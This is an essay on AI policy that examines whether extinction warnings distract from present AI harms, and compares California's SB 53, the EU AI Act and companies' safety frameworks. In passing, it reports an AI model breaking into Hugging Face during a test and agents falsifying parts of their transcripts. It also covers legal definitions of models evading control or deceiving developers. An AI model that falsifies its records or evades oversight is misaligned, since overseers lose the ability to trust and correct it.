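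Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), argues that people are so fixated on superintelligence that they forget the damage flawed AI is already doing. In his main example, from the spring of 2026, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off to support an armed boarding when officials realised the mistake.

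This example fits the complaint badly, because a chatbot error that nearly set two nuclear powers against each other is what someone looking for precursors of catastrophe would want to study. CNN also reported it on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's post, and Marcetic links to articles about AI's harm to students that The New York Times and The Washington Post published in the same fortnight. Editors evidently made some room for present harms at the height of the extinction debate, though they might have made more without it.

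The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who thinks that existential claims may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball's better argument is about blame. Many news reports said the AI model that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and could have switched it off at any time. OpenAI's staff decided in June to let the test continue, which supports her account. So people could hear a lot about an incident but learn little about the company's part in it, and counting news stories would not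 detect this kind of distraction.

In October, Ball added in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

Other critics suspect the motives of those who warn of catastrophe. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. From the political right, David Marcus's column *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026) makes a similar accusation and lists social media addiction and algorithmic bias among the neglected dangers.

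Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls such stories "clearly false". (He helped write *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in the question.) He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid. He answers the charge of bad faith well but hardly addresses the distraction hypothesis. Sincere warnings can displace other news as easily as cynical ones, and Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

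Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also accepts that many people at these companies are sincere. He credits Coxon with revealing how they think, and defends him against personal attacks. But he objects that a decade of talk of catastrophe has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after every warning. Yet Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus himself predicted in October that AI would cost lives, and argued that self-regulation was not enough.

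Some writers who reject or doubt the extinction claims still find them useful. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) tells readers not to worry about AI exterminating them, but thinks the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies. He suggests that Coxon's warning spread so far partly because people already knew about the companies' conduct, the harms of AI and the physical impact of data centres. If so, anger about present harms helped the warning spread, and the warning may now bring more people into a movement that is mostly about those harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* also uses the warnings to ask why private companies have so much power over the future.

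Mollick, Marcetic and Ball all used the extinction debate to publicise other harms, which is the opposite of what the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. Still, editors may have been less interested that month in a piece on deepfakes that didn't mention extinction.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individual concern in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

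In each study, three groups read five headlines and opening texts each, one group about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

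| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
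| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about three of them look true, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.)

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. In the first study, people who read about extinction also came to think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Whatever they read, participants in the third study considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

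Only one result fits the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance at the 5% level after adjustment. Study 3 did not find this fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half the people in Study 2 were British, so a difference between the countries could explain some of the gap between the studies. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect even if it were real.

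The control group read nothing, so the results may not fully apply to ordinary life, where reading about extinction often takes the place of reading about something else. Headlines about extinction may leave existing worries intact but displace a story about a faulty welfare system that would have created a new worry. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas editors have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings.

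A questionnaire given right after a single reading cannot show what happens after weeks of such headlines, and it shows even less about institutions. A foundation's staff respond to their donors and trustees, and legislators respond to lobbyists, colleagues and deadlines. Either group could neglect present harms even if public concern did not change. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against the claim about individual concern but almost none about the other three claims.

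### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the institutional version of the hypothesis as a formal argument, which they assembled from press articles and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation. Companies frame public debate around future risks. Political leaders concentrate their proposals on future AI.
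2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They agree that investment has risen sharply, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Gary Marcus's claim about investors has the same problem, because AI became far more useful during the same decade in which warnings and investment grew.

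On the second effect, they point out that tobacco and energy executives have long dominated policy discussions in their industries, usually by playing down the risks. This shows that executives can have influence without talking about extinction, but such talk could still give them more.

Their reply on the third effect has held up least well. They found limited evidence that companies framed debate around future risks, and noted that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. By October 2026, even Alexander was describing increasingly dire warnings from AI companies, including calls to coordinate a slowdown. But Swoboda and colleagues also argue that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

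In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe crowded out present harms, though it is only one state in one year.

They also reject the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. A rule for present systems may also reduce existential risk. But they concede that some distraction could occur. For example, someone worried about today's AI might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that ineffective.

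The concession is more important than they suggest. Their version of the argument requires all four effects, but a critic needs to show only one. If executives gained influence over one important law by talking about extinction, that could be a serious distraction even if investment had not changed. Swoboda and colleagues have shown that critics asserted a causal link without demonstrating it, and "largely unsupported" is a fair verdict on the evidence they reviewed. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the team is not neutral in this dispute either.

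### Searches, grants and laws

Much of the evidence against crowding out comes from 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news. After that spring, people searched Google at least as often as before for researchers and campaigners known for work on present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, and searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased. Several of these critics also gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around the time of the warnings.

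General interest in AI was also rising, which could have hidden a loss of attention to present harms. A regression on search data from January 2022 onwards is meant to control for this, but most of the links it estimates are too weak to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk were one standard deviation higher, searches about copyright were 0.3 standard deviations lower, while those for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League were 0.3 higher. Neither figure deserves much weight, because "copyright" covers far more than AI, and some other event could easily have affected searches about both existential risk and present harms in the same week.

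Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to groups that do this work, including the Algorithmic Justice League, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for it. However, grants take months to arrange, so a slow change in donors' priorities might not have appeared yet. Gary Marcus estimates that people who warn of doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Even if he is right, that total does not show crowding out, because some of their donors might never have funded work on present harms.

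Staff numbers would be better evidence, provided that someone counted the right staff. Suppose a regulator has ten investigators, all working on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings it moves three of them to dangerous models, and the government pays for five more, two of whom work on present harms:

10 − 3 + 2 = 9

The agency has grown by half, but it has one fewer investigator working on present harms. If the government had assigned four of the new investigators to present harms, the agency would have one more working on them than before. The outcome depends on how much new money the alarm brings in and who decides how to use it, which search trends and opinion polls don't measure.

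In lawmaking, the early evidence mostly counts against the hypothesis that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed months of extinction warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The best evidence for the hypothesis is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the other risks, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do handle them.

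There are few newer figures. A May 2026 headline on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page puts the number of AI bills in the United States at 1,200. The hypothesis is about how lawmakers divide their time, which a total doesn't show. Testing it would require sorting the bills by subject and comparing how many hearings each kind received before and after September 2026.

### Which warnings move people

Campaigners often ask whether warnings of extinction persuade anyone to act. Surveys suggest that people take the danger seriously without expecting it. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. Voters rated AI risks in general as more likely and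 more damaging than the experts did, and were more inclined to want AI development to slow down.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policy should balance all classes of risk, "effectively nullifying" the debate about near and distant dangers. This conclusion goes too far, because the experts' ratings do not measure how much good it would do to spend more on reducing either kind of danger. The expert sample is also weak, because the researchers emailed 8,000 people and got 120 responses, a rate of 1.5%.

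Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would move people to act. They take existential risk seriously and want public pressure for laws to reduce it, but doubt that talking about extinction will create that pressure. Two work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and the others at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank CFG. Their results favour the kind of campaign they advocate, but count against the warnings of extinction that many people who share their fears prefer.

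On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Everyone answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times on average. This method makes people choose between messages, unlike the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi used.

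| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | The same group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
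| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth of six |

Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, because people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Better writing might likewise have improved the result for existential risk. The scores are relative, so the lowest theme could still persuade some people. Respondents also did not have to sign or write anything.

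In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can win a comparison like this because it worries people, even if it gives them no reason to contact a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result for extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and influenced both public opinion and policy. They respond that millions of people then alive remembered the Second World War, and that everyone had seen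 pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, warnings of catastrophe can work once people can connect them to real events. The agent incidents of 2026, which happened after the survey, might have begun to provide that connection.

The response to Coxon's post is consistent with either view. The post reached a vast audience, which suggests that people do not simply avoid the subject. But Trippenbach and colleagues had already accepted that bold warnings attract attention, and argued that they do not lead to action. No protest on the scale that *AI 2027* predicted for Washington took place that autumn.

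These results also bear on the distraction hypothesis, since a theme that nearly every group ranks at or near the bottom seems unlikely to stop people from thinking about jobs and children. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through nearly three years of extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. The public was still able to care about a present harm after all those warnings. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, so concern about every kind of AI risk had plenty of room to grow at the expense of other subjects.

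Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will also help protect against catastrophe. Anger about the suicides, for instance, could lead to compulsory testing before release and independent audits, which would also help to detect more dangerous systems. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental movement. But they warn that lawmakers might pass only an age limit for chatbots. The public would then feel that somebody had dealt with the problem, while the agencies would be no better equipped to test a dangerous model.

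## What each approach asks of laws and company rules

To prevent an AI catastrophe, a lawmaker who thinks in scenarios will name a few disasters and put duties on the developers of the most capable models, since those models would make the disasters possible. A lawmaker who starts from present harms will name the areas where AI already hurts people, such as hiring or lending, and put duties on whoever sells or uses AI there, however simple the system. California has a law of the first kind, and the European Union has rules of both kinds.

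### California's "single incident"

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. It is milder than SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

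Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
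- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* set a threshold 20,000 times as high for deaths and 100 times as high for damage. But low figures make sense in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, because an attack that kills 60 people may result from most of the same steps as one that kills 6 million.

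The words "single incident" restrict SB 53 far more than its figures do. Kasirzadeh had criticised Anthropic's policy for counting only harm that a model "directly caused". SB 53 is broader, since a model need only contribute materially, but it never counts harm that builds up over thousands of incidents, whatever the total. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

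Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it determines whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does if so. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. This is a serious weakness because the law covers what happens inside companies, where journalists see very little.

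### Scenarios and listed uses in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Companies can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how the risk could lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. They may go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Companies therefore use the kind of pathway modelling that researchers do as a routine part of legal compliance, although they may give an estimate as a single word such as "moderate".

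Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, drawing on examples that include discrimination, the concentration of power, and risks to economic security and democratic processes. It should consider whether a risk could set off other risks or a chain reaction, which is how Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway works. The suggested sources of information include incident databases, surveys, and consultations with affected communities. The Code therefore allows a company to use both approaches.

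However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A slow loss of trust that people cause with cheap, ordinary AI does not meet this condition, no matter how severe it becomes.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses are based on present harms. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Suppliers of AI systems for these uses must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. The duties apply even to a small program that ranks job applicants, without anyone having to show that it could contribute to a catastrophe.

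The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. The duties for the most advanced models have applied since August 2025.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses were worried about the original date because there were too few technical standards and guidelines. This offers a practical explanation for the delay, which does not by itself prove that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The same amendment also added rules against present harms. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, lists new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.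 Both bans start on 2 December 2026.

### A billion dollars in small frauds

Suppose that criminals use AI to imitate bank staff in phone calls and messages. Over a year they defraud 200,000 people of $6,000 each on average:

200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion

None of these thefts is big enough to make the national news, but by the end of the year many customers hang up when their real bank calls.

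The thefts meet only some of SB 53's conditions. Its list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense", the legal term for stealing by deception, and the law counts intangible property, so money in a bank account should qualify. The losses total more than $1 billion. But 200,000 thefts by many different gangs are not a single incident, which the law requires. Criminals also choose the victims and direct the calls, and this human oversight takes their conduct outside the law's definition. They may not be using a frontier model, because cloning a voice takes far less computing power. The customers' lost trust is not property, so it would add nothing to the total.

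Suppose instead that one AI agent, built on a frontier model, commits all 200,000 thefts in a weekend with nobody supervising it. A court could well call that a single incident, and the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 does not define "incident", so it is unclear how long such a campaign could last, or how many agents could take part, before it counted as several incidents. The victims lose the same amount either way, and the damage to trust might be similar.

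The distrust could also contribute to a later disaster. Two years later, for example, a rumour could set off a bank run that costs $50 billion because customers no longer believe official reassurances. The bank run would be a single incident, but it would not involve a frontier model doing anything on California's list. SB 53 therefore leaves out the slow build-up and usually the trigger, unless the trigger is something like an AI cyberattack.

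The gangs' frauds are more likely to get attention under the EU Code. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations through personalised targeting, and a signatory might also treat mass fraud as a risk to economic security. If the involvement of a signatory's model leads to "serious harm to property", the company must report this within 15 days of learning of the involvement. The Code sets no minimum sum, and similar incidents can go into one report. A company that knew its model was behind thousands of these frauds would find it hard to justify not reporting them.

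The company might never learn that its model wrote the script. The victim calls the bank and the bank calls the police, but neither the bank nor the police is likely to find out which model was used. The company could also argue that a loss of $6,000 is not serious harm, or that criminals could have done the same with a much weaker model.

The high-risk duties would not help even after December 2027, because defrauding people is not one of the listed uses. Credit assessment is listed, but the Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so the duties don't cover the banks' main defence either. The duties would apply if a bank responded to its losses by using AI to refuse loans to customers who seemed easy to deceive.

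| Rule | Many gangs, over a year | One unsupervised agent, in a weekend |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Probably covered, if the agent runs on a frontier model |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly reportable, if a company learns of its model's part | Reportable on the same condition, which a single company could meet more easily |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered |

AI laws may not need to cover the money lost to fraud, since fraud is already a crime and bank supervisors watch for losses. There is a stronger case for covering fraud's effect on trust, because a bank supervisor has little reason to ask whether fraud has made people harder to reach by phone in an emergency.

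### Threat scenarios in company frameworks

SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Meta's framework starts from the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent. For each one, Meta uses "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" and maps the causal pathways that could lead to it. One outcome is an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. The scenario includes a purpose for the attack, such as demanding a ransom, and Meta lists examples of the capabilities that would make the attack possible, so the company has specific capabilities to test for.

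Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 31%, and the others scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's method resembles the fault trees that engineers use, but without the numbers. No company publishes a probability or severity score for its scenarios, so outsiders can't tell which ones each company considers most dangerous.

Most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta select risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". If a risk has to meet every criterion, the bank frauds would probably not qualify, because fraud is not new and a bank can refund each victim. The loss of trust might be irremediable, but the AI company would have to foresee this, and gradual damage can look repairable until quite late.

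The term "threat modelling" may narrow the search further because, as Chin points out, it implies an attacker, and some AI risks do not clearly involve one. For example, there is no attacker when hospitals gradually come to depend on the same AI model and their staff forget how to work without it. Chin also notes that companies typically base their capability tests on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, rather than on gradual loss of control, environmental damage or conflict between states.

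The frameworks also do little to look for kinds of risk that companies have not already identified. No company scored above 10% on this. That should worry people who prefer scenarios, because a company can test thoroughly for every risk on its list and still miss a catastrophe that is not on it.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The scores cover what companies had promised in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. Some scores are out of date, since Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. SaferAI, which ran the study, also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

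SB 53 gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise that it "may consider" pausing development is almost impossible to violate. Stelling and colleagues found much language like this, along with commitments that companies had weakened without clearly explaining why. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest of them.

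### Kasirzadeh's two tiers

Kasirzadeh argues that separate rules for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave blind spots where harm can build up, and calls this "the risk fragmentation problem". She proposes a two-tier framework.

One tier would address accumulating harm. Each body in a network would monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns with the others, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. In the fraud case, a bank supervisor would see the losses, a telecoms regulator would see the fake calls, and an emergency agency would see how many people ignored its last warning. The network would combine their findings.

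The other tier, for decisive catastrophes, would put the most advanced AI development under central oversight, with international monitoring, strict protocols for developers and a coordinated emergency response. Kasirzadeh compares it to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

Existing law provides much more of the central tier than of the other tier. Companies already have to assess their most capable models and give officials some of the results, and the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to order a model's withdrawal. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, and neither law establishes international monitoring. Most countries already have the sector regulators that the other tier needs, but don't require them to look for AI's combined effects.

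Both tiers would need scenarios as well as records of real incidents. The bodies in the network could measure thousands of things, so someone has to write a scenario to explain why a particular one, such as answering the phone, is worth measuring. The central tier would have to check its scenarios against what has happened.

### Indicators, thresholds and powers

Kasirzadeh leaves open how to recognise that disruptions have become critical. As with the buffer in the earlier toy example, much depends on recovery, so counting frauds would not be enough. Suppose that a regulator surveys how many customers would act on a genuine warning from their bank. Waves of fraud arrive every six months, and each lowers the figure by 10 percentage points. If half of the lost trust returns within two months, an eighth of the loss remains when the next wave arrives. After many waves, the low point settles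 at:

10 / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 11 points below normal

If it takes eight months for half of the trust to return, about 59.5% of the loss remains when the next wave arrives:

10 / (1 − 0.595) ≈ 25 points below normal

The loss of trust more than doubles, so recovery time would be a useful indicator. Ecologists likewise treat slower recovery as a possible sign that a lake or forest is near a tipping point.

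Nobody knows the point at which society collapses, but a threshold only has to mark the point at which a precaution becomes worth taking. If recovery time doubled, for instance, the regulators could be required to hold a joint review, which would do little harm if the alarm was false. An order to suspend voice-cloning services would need much stronger evidence, because many people use them legitimately. Officials would have to set these thresholds in advance, or each agency could argue at the time that its own figures were not bad enough.

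The regulators would also need powers beyond their own sectors, so that they could demand data from banks, phone companies and AI developers even when no single event was serious, and share it with each other. Someone would need the authority to act on the combined data, perhaps by making banks delay large payments to new recipients. The regulators would need enough staff, too. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter warned that nobody at the European AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

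Incident reports supply only some of this.

| What the regulators would need | Reports under SB 53 | Reports under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Many small harms added together | No | Partly, because similar serious incidents can share a report |
| Near misses | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Yes, if they belong to a pattern connected with a serious incident |
| Causes | A short, plain statement of what happened | The chain of events and an analysis of root causes |
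| Speed of recovery | No | No |
| Access for other regulators | At the state's discretion | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

SB 53 has gaps even for sudden catastrophes. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

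The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficult case under this definition. Nobody was injured, and although some agents falsified small parts of their transcripts, OpenAI could argue that this did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The company first judges for itself whether to report, even though it would suffer from the publicity. The EU Code fits the event better because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear whether the Code covers a prototype that the developer never meant to release.

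Outside researchers will not learn much from California's reports. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and requires only a yearly summary, starting in January 2027, with anonymised and combined details. Some secrecy is justified, for example to avoid revealing a weakness that others could exploit. But researchers looking for precursors need to know what failed in each case, which a combined summary will not show.

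Federal rules could replace California's incident reporting. A developer may instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is at least roughly as strict and the state's Office of Emergency Services designates it. Voluntary commitments that AI companies make to the White House would not qualify on their own. If Congress copied SB 53 instead, the enforcement problem that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes would become national, and so would the rule that only a single incident can be a catastrophe.
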